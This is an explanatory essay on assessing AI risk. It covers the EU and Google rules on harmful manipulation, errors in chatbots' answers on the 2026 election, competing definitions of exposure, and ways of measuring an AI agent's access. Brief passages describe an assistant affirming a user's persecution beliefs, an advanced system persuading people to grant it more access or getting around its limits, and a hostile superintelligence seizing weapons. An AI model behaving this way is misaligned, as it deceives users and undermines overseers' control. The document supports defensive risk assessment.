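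Regulators and developers have written rules for only part of this range. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists harmful manipulation as one of four mandatory risks. It describes this roughly as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Manipulation therefore doesn't have to be large-scale to qualify, and the description would cover manipulating the air traffic controller if that job counts as high-stakes.

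The Code depends mostly on the word "distortion" to exclude honest argument. Its list of capabilities does not help, because a single entry, as Prandi and colleagues set out the list, covers the ability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive". A developer that tested for this capability with an experiment like Hackenburg's would get one score for manipulation, persuasion and deception together.

Companies that sign the Code commit to developing scenarios for each risk and setting their own criteria for what is acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Because the Code sets no numerical threshold, two companies could find the same effect in the same experiment and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is acceptable, without either breaking its commitments. Signatories were still working out the details when a European Commission taskforce discussed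 how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models with powerful manipulative capabilities that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". This defines the hazard by what a model can do, and does not mention whether the new beliefs are true or whether people consented to the change.

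The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for each risk, meaning the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. Google treats a model below every level as an acceptable risk. A model that reaches any level needs safeguards and a structured safety argument before Google releases it. For biological and similar weapons, Google also has a lower level that triggers lighter measures, but it has not set one for manipulation.

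The framework classes manipulation as misuse, which requires someone who intends harm. The case of the assistant that confirmed a user's persecution story would not count as misuse, because no third party was using the assistant against him. Most of the worrying conversations that Sharma and colleagues found would probably fall outside the framework for the same reason, although Google's other policies could cover them.

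Google may also consider what other public models can do, on the reasoning that one more model adds little risk if similar ones are already available. That reasoning could considerably weaken the threshold for persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model. If persuasive models are cheap and common, each new one can look acceptable while the total amount of persuasion keeps growing.

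Neither "systematically" nor "substantially" has a numerical definition. A measurable version might require that a model, when told to persuade, shift people's voting intentions by at least five points more than a professional canvasser could, with half of the effect remaining after a month. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, which would fall short of that requirement but meet one of a third. The result can therefore depend as much on the chosen period and fraction as on the model's ability.

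Google DeepMind (2026) calls the manipulation level "exploratory" and has begun developing measurements for it. In a study published in March, researchers randomly assigned participants to material without AI, an AI explicitly told to steer them, or an AI not explicitly told to do so. They measured both behaviour and attitudes, and separated efficacy (whether manipulation works) from propensity (how readily a model attempts it). A model could score high on one and low on the other, and a criminal who can instruct the model would care mainly about efficacy.

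### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 show how hard it is to estimate the harm from AI's confident errors. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Suppose a test of several chatbots before the election found that 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated.

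The two figures cannot be multiplied to estimate how many adults chatbots misled about the election (0.21 × 0.14 = 0.029, or 29 of every 1,000), because they concern different questions. The 14% is about how to vote, and the 21% is about whom or what to vote for. Somebody who asks a chatbot to explain a candidate's tax plan is not exposed to a mistake about polling hours.

The same poll contains a better match. Labow reports that 12% of adults had used AI or planned to use it to find out how to vote, and 10% to find out how to register. The 12% figure gives about 17 people in every 1,000, but that estimate is not reliable either.

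One reason is that the 14% is a share of answers, not of people. If each person asked five questions and the errors were independent, the probability of at least one wrong answer would be 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53%, and the number of people would rise from 17 to 64. The errors are probably not independent, since a chatbot that has missed a change in a state's law may get several answers wrong for the same voter.

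The 14% is also an average across chatbots that people do not use equally. Suppose one chatbot in the test got 5% of its answers wrong and another got 30% wrong. If everyone in the 12% had asked the first chatbot a single question, 6 people in 1,000 would have received a wrong answer, compared with 36 if they had all asked the second.

The error rate also depends on which questions are asked. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The questions were not specifically about voting logistics, so this figure cannot simply replace the 14%. Election rules also differ between states and often between counties, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out, so the error rate in one county could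 be far from the average. Even two voters in the same place may get different answers, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

The poll is also an imperfect measure of AI use. Some people who planned to use AI will not have done so. Others may have used it without thinking of it as AI use, since 60% of Americans say they read the AI-generated summaries in search results, according to ISD. A voter who searched for "polling place hours" and read the summary might well have told the pollster that they had not used AI.

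Most importantly, neither figure shows who acted on a wrong answer. If the polls close at 8 p.m., a voter told 7 p.m. may just vote earlier, but one told 9 p.m. may miss the chance to vote unless they check the county's website first.

Two sets of invented but plausible assumptions show how much this matters. In the first, 17 adults in 1,000 receive a wrong answer, a quarter of them rely on it, and a fifth of the errors relied on are serious enough to make someone lose their vote, which gives about one lost vote per 1,000 adults. In the second, 64 in 1,000 receive a wrong answer, three-quarters rely on it, and half of those errors are that serious, which gives 24 lost votes per 1,000. Both results are compatible with the 14% and the 12%.

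To get a better estimate, researchers would need to follow the same people throughout. They could recruit a panel of voters before an election, get permission to record what the voters asked chatbots and what the chatbots answered, check the answers against local rules, and find out afterwards who voted and who tried but could not. They would also need a comparison group that used ordinary search or official websites, because people also get election rules wrong without using AI.

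## What exposure means when the source is an AI system

The estimate of lost votes in the midterms started from the number of people a chatbot's mistakes could reach, which disaster planners would call exposure. An assessor can begin by counting users if the chatbot only answers questions. When an agent can also move money or change records, the assessor also needs to know which accounts and systems it can access. Writers on AI use "exposure" both for the number of people reached and for this access.

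### Who could be harmed, and what the system can reach

In the flood example, the exposure was 200 houses. The river's reach is the low ground that its water can cover. It depends mostly on rainfall and terrain, and planners treat it as part of the hazard. Exposure then includes only what people have put on that ground.

A bank, by contrast, decides what its AI agent can reach. Suppose a payment agent that has handled only suppliers' invoices gets permission to edit the payroll of a business customer with 4,000 employees. This single change of settings gives the agent access to one more database and exposes 4,000 more people to its mistakes. The nearest equivalent for a flood would be a dam operator opening a gate. None of the employees has moved house, signed up for anything or heard of the agent.

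Hendrycks and Mazeika give an example that fits an AI agent better than a river does. A company that uses outside vendors risks a data leak. It can choose more trustworthy vendors (reducing the hazard), encrypt the data (reducing vulnerability) or keep vendors out of the rooms where it stores the data (reducing exposure). An agent with a password is much like a vendor with a keycard, because the company can revoke the access of both.

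What an AI system can reach is a poor measure of how many people it could harm. An agent might have full control of a test account that contains no money and so be unable to harm anyone, while a chatbot with no tools might give bad medical advice to ten million people. The terms are clearer if "exposure" means the people and things that could be harmed and "access" means what the system can reach. Access is then one piece of evidence about exposure.

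### How the published definitions differ

*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) defines exposure as what could be harmed, much as disaster planners do. It uses exposure to explain why a fairly mild system can still carry a large risk. A recommender system, which chooses the videos or adverts that people see, may do little damage to any one person, but it influences almost everybody on a popular platform. A social robot in a care home interacts with few people, and its errors are mostly social, such as misreading a resident's mood. The main concern there is the residents' vulnerability. Exposure can also extend far beyond a system's users, since emissions from training and running models affect people who have never used one.

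Zanotti and colleagues suggest releasing a new general-purpose system to a limited number of users at first, which reduces exposure. They also suggest keeping these systems out of some uses, such as medical diagnosis, but they count this as reducing the *hazard*. Matteucci and colleagues would count it as reducing exposure, because their definition of exposure covers the deployment context "or the extent of the area in which the hazard could have an impact". This definition includes both the system's surroundings and the things it could harm.

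This disagreement arises because each group means something different by "hazard". If the hazard is a wrong diagnosis, a ban on diagnosis removes it. If the hazard is something in the model itself, such as a tendency to make things up, the ban leaves the hazard unchanged but stops patients from being exposed to it. Either definition works if an assessor uses it consistently.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines vulnerability as the combination of exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is how far an organisation's or group's people, operations and assets "interact with or are dependent on AI systems", and sensitivity is how much harm the organisation or group would suffer if the hazard occurred. Multiplying the survey's vulnerability ratings by a separate figure for exposure would therefore count exposure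 twice.

A combined rating also hides why it is high or low. The experts rated companies that supply computing power and data for AI as the least vulnerable group, although these companies work with AI constantly. Presumably they have high exposure and low sensitivity, but a single rating can't separate the two. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, uses "exposed" and "vulnerable" interchangeably, with a heading about the "most exposed sectors" above a sentence about the most vulnerable ones.

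Defining exposure by contact with AI also leaves people out. If a terrorist group used a model to help design a pathogen, someone who had never touched a computer could still catch the disease. That person is exposed to the hazard without interacting with AI or depending on it.

Some definitions attach exposure and vulnerability to different things. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023), the exposed elements are people, property and systems in zones affected by AI hazards, but vulnerability belongs to the AI system and related artefacts. A flood risk assessment would normally apply both terms to the same things, such as the houses on a flood plain.

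*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model from the UN's climate panel and first defines exposure as what the source of a hazard might affect. Its example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It lists legal principles such as equality and the right to a defence under exposure, and the defendant's ethnicity and poverty under vulnerability. But its explanation of how to judge severity treats the AI system and its applications as the "exposed asset". A court that followed this step literally might examine the software's weaknesses when it should examine the defendant's situation.

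### Exposure as an interface

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) addresses threats to humanity's survival from any source. It defines exposure as the interface between a hazard and a vulnerability, including the number, scope and nature of the points where the two meet. In an earthquake, the vulnerability is that buildings collapse when the ground shakes, and the exposure is that they stand in an earthquake zone.

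This definition suits AI because an interface describes both what a system can reach and what is exposed to it. For example, the payment agent's login to the payroll database gives the agent access and exposes the employees. But interfaces are hard to count, since one login that affects 4,000 people could be counted as one interface or 4,000.

Liu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of exposure by how it comes about:

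- *Ontological* exposure comes from merely existing, for example on a planet with supervolcanoes. AI offers few examples, because somebody has to build an AI system and connect it to something.
- *Passive* exposure is an indirect result of arrangements that people made for another purpose. A patient might be exposed in this way because the hospital uses a model to schedule operations.
- *Active* exposure results directly from such arrangements. The bank creates it by connecting its agent to the payroll.
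- *Intentional* exposure is there on purpose, like the danger from nuclear weapons that a state keeps as a deterrent. A military could create it by letting an AI system launch counter-attacks, so that enemies would expect automatic retaliation.

Liu and colleagues also use the intentional category for exposure that people knowingly accept. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans, knowing the city would remain unsafe. People had reasons of culture, history and livelihood to return. A bank that gives its agent more access to save on wages makes a similar choice, except that much of the exposure falls on its customers.

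The categories help to identify who could reduce an exposure. The bank can disconnect the payroll right away, but the patient may not know that the hospital uses a model. The categories are less reliable for deciding what counts as exposure. Liu and colleagues list AI as a source of passive exposure, "misaligned" AI as an intentional vulnerability, and AI among the technologies that pose existential hazards.

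### The line between exposure and vulnerability

A workable way to separate exposure from vulnerability is to imagine that the AI system fails tomorrow. The exposure is the people, payments or decisions that the failure would affect, and the vulnerability is how badly it would damage each of them. Dependence on AI, which Saeri and colleagues classify as exposure, often needs to be split between the two.

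Take two hospitals that use a model to read scans. The county hospital sends it 200 of its 400 daily scans, and its radiologists are fully occupied with the rest. The city hospital sends it all 400, but has radiologists on other duties who could read 300 in an emergency. If the model stops working for a day, the results are as follows:

| | County hospital | City hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that depend on the model (exposure) | 200 | 400 |
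| Share delayed if it fails (vulnerability) | 100% | 25% |
| Scans delayed | 200 | 100 |

The city hospital is twice as exposed but has half as many delays. Saying that both hospitals "rely on one model" would hide this difference.

Now suppose the county hospital's emergency plan is to send urgent scans to a third hospital nearby. The plan fails if that hospital uses the same model, because both lose it at once. The county hospital still sends 200 scans a day to the model, so its exposure has not changed, but its vulnerability depends on which model its neighbour uses. For the region as a whole, the shared model increases exposure, since one fault can now reach patients at both hospitals.

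Liu and colleagues take the wider view of exposure and include shared infrastructure such as the internet and energy markets, but they list centralised electricity grids under vulnerability. Both classifications are defensible, and an assessor has to choose between them based on whether the analysis covers one hospital or a region.

Trust in a chatbot can increase both factors. Suppose the retired customer who asked her bank's chatbot about her savings puts 10 questions about money to it in the first year. She acts on one answer in ten without checking it. A few years later she trusts the chatbot, asks it 50 questions a year and acts on half the answers unchecked. If 4% of answers are wrong throughout, the number of wrong answers she acts on unchecked rises from

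10 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.04 a year

to

50 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 1 a year.

The chatbot is no worse than before, but her exposure is five times as high because she asks it more. Her vulnerability is also five times as high, because she checks its answers less.

A manual fallback mostly affects vulnerability. Here it would make the bank less vulnerable to outages but not to fraud. The payment agent makes about 1,000 payments each working day. If staff could make 600 by hand, a one-day outage would delay 400 payments instead of 1,000. The fallback would not help against forged invoices, because the agent would keep running and nobody would know to take over.

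The bank could instead have staff make the 50 largest payments by hand every day. This would reduce its exposure to outages and errors by the agent and keep the staff in practice. If nobody has used the fallback for three years, staff may not be able to make anywhere near 600 payments.

Some disaster planners would count the fallback as capacity, UNDRR's fourth term, but Zanotti and colleagues note that analysts usually treat capacity as part of vulnerability.

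### Which measures change which factor

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish measures that change what AI can do or who can get it from measures that adapt the rest of society to AI. They argue that society needs more adaptation because controlling AI at the source gets harder as the cost of developing it falls. By one estimate, the computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Developers can also leave safeguards out, and users can remove them.

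They divide adaptation into three stages. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI more difficult or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear phishing emails, which are messages tailored to trick particular employees into giving away access to a company's secrets. Sorting their measures by risk factor produces different groups from sorting them by stage:

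| Measure | Stage | Factor it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Punish offenders, which deters others | Avoidance | Hazard: fewer attacks |
| Make employees' contact details hard to find | Avoidance | Exposure: fewer employees receive the emails |
| Let very few employees open the most sensitive files | Defence | Exposure: most employees have no access to give away |
| Train employees to recognise phishing | Defence | Vulnerability: fewer recipients fall for it |
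| Plant misleading documents among the real ones | Remedy | Vulnerability: the stolen files do less damage |

The first row uses "hazard" in the disaster planners' sense. Under Guide 51, deterrence would change only the probability of harm.

Measures that reduce exposure appear on both sides of Bernardi and colleagues' division between adaptation and measures applied to the AI system. Releasing a model gradually to more users limits what the system can harm, but it counts as controlling the model's spread, not as adaptation. Measures applied to the AI system can therefore reduce exposure as well as the hazard. Denying an AI system access to the equipment it would need to carry out a harmful action also limits what it can harm, and this counts as adaptation.

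Gradual release also has a drawback that clearing houses from a flood plain does not. Zanotti and colleagues point out that some of AI's risks may emerge only when very many people use a system. A smaller test endangers fewer people but reveals less about what would happen at full scale.

A measure can also reduce vulnerability to one hazard but not to another. Bernardi and colleagues recommend backup power for hospitals in case terrorists use AI to attack the electricity grid. Backup power would not protect patients from a faulty diagnostic model, and it would keep that model running during an outage.

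### Exposed jobs and insurers' exposure

Labour economists call a job "exposed" to AI if AI could do, or speed up, a large share of its tasks. If those tasks take up 60% of a radiologist's week, a study might give the job a score of 0.6. A worker whose job scores high might lose it, earn more or finish sooner. The score measures what AI could do, not what the employer has installed, so a radiologist's job can be highly exposed at a hospital that has no AI, even though the patients there have no exposure to a model's mistakes.

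An insurer's exposure is the amount it might have to pay. If it covers 1,000 banks against errors by AI agents, for up to $1 million each, its maximum exposure is $1 billion. If half the banks cancel their policies, that falls to $500 million, but the exposure of the banks' customers stays the same because the agents are still making the same payments for them.

These meanings are easy to confuse with the one used in risk assessment. Saeri and colleagues define exposure by contact with AI systems, but also write about AI developers' exposure to liability and industries exposed to job displacement. Liability and job displacement are harms, so "exposed to" here means little more than "likely to suffer".

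### When everyone is exposed

Some people think exposure is a useless concept when the risk is human extinction. Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research for forecasters, gives their reason as "everyone is exposed by definition". The argument assumes, first, that exposure deserves separate analysis only if it differs between people or somebody can change it, and second, that a hazard capable of causing extinction reaches everyone, whatever anybody does. If both assumptions are true, an assessor can set exposure at 100% and go on to study the hazard.

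This is right for a few hazards. Liu and colleagues concede that exposure and vulnerability hardly matter if a physics experiment makes our part of space uninhabitable. But the second premise is doubtful for most proposed AI catastrophes, because it treats the final outcome as if it were the situation at the start. If everyone eventually dies, the hazard did reach everyone, but perhaps by different routes and at different times.

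Exposure varies with the route by which harm spreads, when it arrives, and how much people depend on the systems affected, and people can change all three. An engineered pathogen travels with people and goods, so it would probably reach an airport before a remote island. A collapse of automated food distribution would hit a city within days, while a village that grows its own food might barely be affected at first. An AI system that seized control of weapons could initially use only those connected to a network it could enter.

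Cooke gives the example of a refuge on an island. Suppose such a refuge keeps 1,000 people out of a pathogen's reach. In a world of about 8 billion people, that reduces the number exposed by roughly 0.00001%, which would be lost to rounding in any estimate of expected deaths. Yet if those people could rebuild a population, the refuge would prevent a catastrophe from becoming extinction. An assessor who measures exposure only by the number of people exposed would miss this reason for building it.

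A sceptic could reasonably reply that refuges are a special case, and that a hostile superintelligence would search for them. A flood can't search for houses on higher ground, but a sufficiently capable AI system might extend its own access, so the size of the hazard would help determine the exposure. Distance might only delay the harm from such a system.

Cooke answers that even a malevolent superintelligence did not always exist, so it makes sense to ask what steps took people from wholly unexposed to wholly exposed, and where somebody could have intervened. The sceptic might say that this is just studying how the hazard arose, which is fair for the steps that created the system but less so for the later steps that gave it access. Developers could run the same model on an isolated computer or give it the passwords to a thousand companies' servers.

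Liu and colleagues also argue against concentrating on the hazard, because societies that depend on the same tightly connected infrastructure could collapse after a shock that would once have been minor. The initial hazard might be as ordinary as a faulty software update, and most of the danger would come from how many essential services it could reach.

The objection is therefore strongest once a hostile and very capable system is already at large. Before then, people can still limit its access even if they can't move anyone out of danger. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2023 US bill to stop autonomous AI from launching nuclear weapons. Such a law would close one route by which an AI system could harm people, without moving anyone further from a missile.

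## Measuring an AI system's access

An AI system's access is the tools, accounts, data and infrastructure through which it can have effects, directly or through people. Assessors can inspect access more easily than most other parts of AI risk, because somebody usually has to create a login or change a setting to grant it. Access differs from autonomy, which is how far a system can proceed without direction. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) treats autonomy as separate from an agent's "action space", the set of actions that its tools make possible. An agent connected to a bank's whole payment system has a large action space but little autonomy if a person has to confirm every payment.

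### What to record

An assessor could describe the access of the bank's payment agent in seven entries:

| Component | What to record | Entry for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and accounts | Every system the agent can log in to | Payment software, supplier files, email |
| Rights | Whether it can only read, or also write | Reads supplier files, creates payments, sends email |
| Limits | Caps on money or volume | 250 payments and $5 million a day for each copy |
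| Reversibility | Which actions staff can undo, and for how long | Staff can usually recall a payment on the same day, but cannot unsend an email |
| Approval | Which actions need a person's agreement | Payments of $10,000 or more |
| Duration | When the agent runs, and how long it runs before anyone checks | Runs every day; staff read its summaries on working days |
| Copies | How many run at once | Four |

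The entries are most useful when combined. Each copy can make 250 payments a day of just under $10,000 each without approval, so the four copies together can move almost $10 million a day. If nobody checks from Friday morning to Monday morning, they can move almost $30 million. The agent would normally move far less, but nobody could calculate this maximum from the approval threshold or the $5 million cap alone. The bank could lower the maximum by capping the copies' combined payments or having someone read the summaries on Saturdays. It should also expect the copies to make the same mistakes at the same time, since they share a model.

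An assessor can find some of the entries without running the agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score an agent's impact and the oversight it receives by reading its orchestration code, the software that connects the model to its tools and determines when to involve a person. For the payment agent, the code might show that large payments need a manager's approval, but not whether the manager reads them before approving.

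### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025), addresses AI systems that cause severe harm and that people struggle or fail to stop. Researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to such a loss of control, and about how strong those capabilities would have to be. The playbook concentrates on access because a company can decide what to connect to its AI system before that disagreement is resolved.

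The playbook examines three things:

- The *deployment context* combines the environment with the use case. An AI system that transcribes documents for a military archive works in the same environment as one that helps to select targets, but only the second deployment is high-stakes.
- *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world, such as an email account or a computer on which it can run code.
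- *Permissions* are the actions that people have authorised the system to take with those affordances.

A system needs both an affordance and the matching permission. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can open a social media site and read posts but lacks permission to publish them. Another system might have permission to publish but no connection to the site.

Suppose the bank wants its payment agent to tell employees of a business customer when their wages will arrive. Under the playbook, the bank would first decide whether the context is high-stakes and consider how a failure could spread to connected systems. It would then ask whether the task requires a connection to the payroll database and examine every action the connection would allow, including changing salaries and adding employees. Finally, it would limit the agent to the permissions the task needs, so that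 it could read pay dates but not change anything. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege.

An assessor needs to record how an organization enforces each restriction on an AI agent's access. For example, a bank can withhold permission to edit salaries by instructing the agent not to edit them or by setting the database to reject its edits. If the agent misunderstands the instruction, only the database setting will stop it.

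The playbook helps users decide which rights to remove, but it does not estimate how much risk remains. Stix and colleagues also expect it to become less effective over time. Restrictions make a system less useful, so companies will have commercial reasons to loosen them. A much more advanced system might also persuade people to grant it more access, or it might get around the limits by itself.

### Blast radius and unused rights

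Nagaraj and Lee propose a formula that includes access as a quantity. They adapt it from bank lending, where the expected loss on a loan is the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt the bank would lose, times the amount owed at default. For an AI agent, the formula becomes

expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius.

The probability depends on how long the agent works without review. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is

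1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

With h at 0.1%, this is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200. (Nagaraj and Lee describe the growth as faster than proportional, but their formula makes it slightly slower.)

Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance that someone detects the harm in time and can repair it. Blast radius is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars that an action could affect. Nagaraj and Lee also suggest that institutions keep a register of their agents and sort them into tiers by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius.

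In the lending formula, exposure includes what a borrower owes plus part of any unused credit line, because borrowers in trouble tend to draw on such lines before they default. A "credit conversion factor" sets how much of the unused credit counts. Nagaraj and Lee propose a similar "capability conversion factor" for permissions that an AI agent has but does not normally use, since an attack or other stress could lead to their use.

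Suppose the payment agent works with 10,000 supplier records in normal use, but its account also has unused rights to edit 990,000 more. With a conversion factor of 0.2, its effective reach is

10,000 + 0.2 × 990,000 = 208,000 records.

Suppose also that the chance of a harmful action is 1% a year and that each damaged record costs $50. Staff would detect the damage in time in 80% of cases and could repair it in 75% of those, so ψ is 0.6 and the severity is $20 per record. The expected harm is then

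0.01 × $20 × 208,000 = $41,600 a year.

An assessor who counted only the records in normal use would get $2,000. If the harm were a leak, nobody could make the records secret again, so ψ would be zero and the expected harm would be $104,000.

This calculation assumes that every record the agent can reach is damaged. That might be right for a faulty command that overwrites a whole database, but an agent that mistypes one account number damages only one record. For such mistakes, the assessor would have to use a much smaller blast radius.

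The factor of 0.2 can also mean two things. Every harmful event might reach a fifth of the extra records, for a total of 208,000 each time. Or one event in five might reach all of them, for a total of a million, while the others reach only 10,000. The average is the same in both cases, but a bank that could cope with 208,000 damaged records might not survive a million.

The factor has no established value, and the result depends heavily on it. A factor of 0.05 would give 59,500 records, and a factor of 0.5 would give 505,000. The factor is also likely to be highest during an attack, when a harmful action is more probable and the attacker may be hiding the damage from staff. Because the three factors rise together, multiplying their separate averages underestimates the expected harm. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, which uses invented parameters, the true expected harm was 2.1 times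 that product.

The most obvious decision is to remove the unused rights, and the bank can make it without knowing the factor. The agent's reach would fall to 10,000 records, which would cut its effective reach by 83% even if the factor were only 0.05.

### Granted access and usable access

A bank's agent may have more or less access than the bank believes it has granted. For example, the agent may have a password for a database that the bank's network blocks it from reaching. Access that the bank doesn't know about is more dangerous, and the most common way of connecting agents to tools makes it easy to overlook.

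The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, lets a program called an MCP server offer an agent tools, such as reading a calendar or sending an email. A server on the user's own computer "runs with your user account permissions", according to documentation cited in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). A server that offers only a calendar tool may run under an account that can also open payroll files. An assessor should check the account's permissions as well as the tool's description.

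"Shadow AI" refers to agents that employees install on company machines without approval. The bank's register would not list these agents, however carefully the bank had recorded the approved ones.

### What agents can do in practice

Three studies from 2026 looked at agents' access more widely, and each measured something different. Stein counted the available tools, collecting 177,436 from 19,388 MCP servers that developers had published on GitHub or in Smithery, a directory of servers, between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

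Action tools made up only 36% of the published tools, but their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period. The share for general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50%. This makes a list of tools less informative, because an agent can use the same browser tool to read a train timetable or submit a bank transfer.

The number of servers that could make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of tools grew 36-fold in about the same time, so payment tools seem to have spread about as fast as tools overall.

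Downloads are a weak measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and a download shows only that someone installed a server. The study also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If someone installed a server with one reading tool and nine editing tools but used only the reading tool, the study would still count nine uses of action tools. The data leave out private tools, which probably include most of the tools banks build for themselves. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound on the actions available to agents.

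Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, by agents in products that customers had built on Claude. Claude also classified the calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

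The last figure is a share of calls, and a task can involve many calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, 55% of tasks with 100 calls would include at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of agent, but the study cannot show this because Anthropic could not reliably link calls into sessions. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from simulated ones. It regards its figures for human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, though Claude may also have missed reviews done later in a customer's own systems.

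Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own coding agent. Newer users let the agent work without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they may have been supervising it differently rather than less. The "approval" entry in an assessor's table can therefore become wrong just because people get used to an agent.

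The median turn, from when Claude Code started work until it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Short turns can still add up to many hours of use. Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week in a later report, which used data up to April 2026.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, drawn from public documents and correspondence with developers. Three command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files, while four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Twenty of the 30 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others could act on their own but had none. On some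 business platforms, customers could not stop one agent without stopping them all.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They included only agents that could write to a computer and choose their own tools, so the index cannot be used to estimate how common such access is among AI products. For products that customers configure themselves, the index describes the most capable version a customer could readily set up, so the bank's own version might have far fewer access rights.

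The index also shows how little outsiders can learn. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. They distinguish "none found" from "none" because a company may have a control it has not described. When they sent companies their entries to correct, only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

More openness from developers would only partly solve this problem. The company that sells an agent-building platform may not know which databases a bank has connected to it, and the bank cannot inspect the model inside the platform. An outside assessor would therefore need the bank's list of permissions, which the bank has little reason to publish and may want to keep secret from criminals.

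### Counting users

Regulators who cannot see what a system is connected to can at least ask how many people use it. The EU AI Act allows for both kinds of evidence. Annex XIII, as the EU originally adopted it, lists what the European Commission must consider when it decides whether to designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the model's provider. Three of the criteria concern access or reach:

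- Evaluations of the model should take into account its autonomy and "the tools it has access to".
- The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.
- The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that typically underlie AI agents, although it calls its views on agents preliminary. But tool use is an awkward criterion for a model, because each customer can connect the same model to different tools.

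A threshold of 10,000 business users is easy to check but is a crude measure of how many people a model reaches. Ten thousand florists who use a model to answer questions about opening hours would meet the threshold, while a payment company that uses the model to serve 40 million people would count as one business user. An explanatory passage in the EU AI Act refers more broadly to the number of users a model "may affect", which is closer to what an assessor wants to know but much harder to count.

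Counts of registered users do not measure access to a model with downloadable weights. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up the network, can run the model on their own computers, copy it and pass it on without registering with the developer. A model could have no registered users while millions of people rely on products built with it.

The number of downloads is a poor measure of how many people a downloadable model reaches. One company might download a model once and use it to serve a million customers, while another's automated tests download the same file every night. The developer also doesn't know which tools people have connected to their copies, and can't revoke the permissions those people gave the model. The Commission could still designate such a model under other criteria in Annex XIII, such as its size, the computation used to train it or its test results, but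 these describe the model itself and are weak evidence of its reach.

### Access through people

A chatbot with no tools can still affect anything within reach of the people who follow its advice. Suppose 200 clerks at a bank ask an internal chatbot how to handle unusual payments, and each clerk can release up to $50,000 a day. The chatbot has no accounts of its own, so its direct reach is zero, but it could influence up to $10 million a day through the clerks. This figure does not show who would lose the money.

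An assessor could borrow the idea of a conversion factor here. If the clerks followed a tenth of the chatbot's advice without checking it, a factor of 0.1 would give an effective reach of $1 million a day. This is even rougher than the calculation for unused rights, because people do not check all advice equally. A clerk who accepts a routine answer would probably question a suggestion to send $50,000 to a stranger. However, people can do things that no software account allows, such as unlocking a storeroom or reassuring a worried customer by phone.

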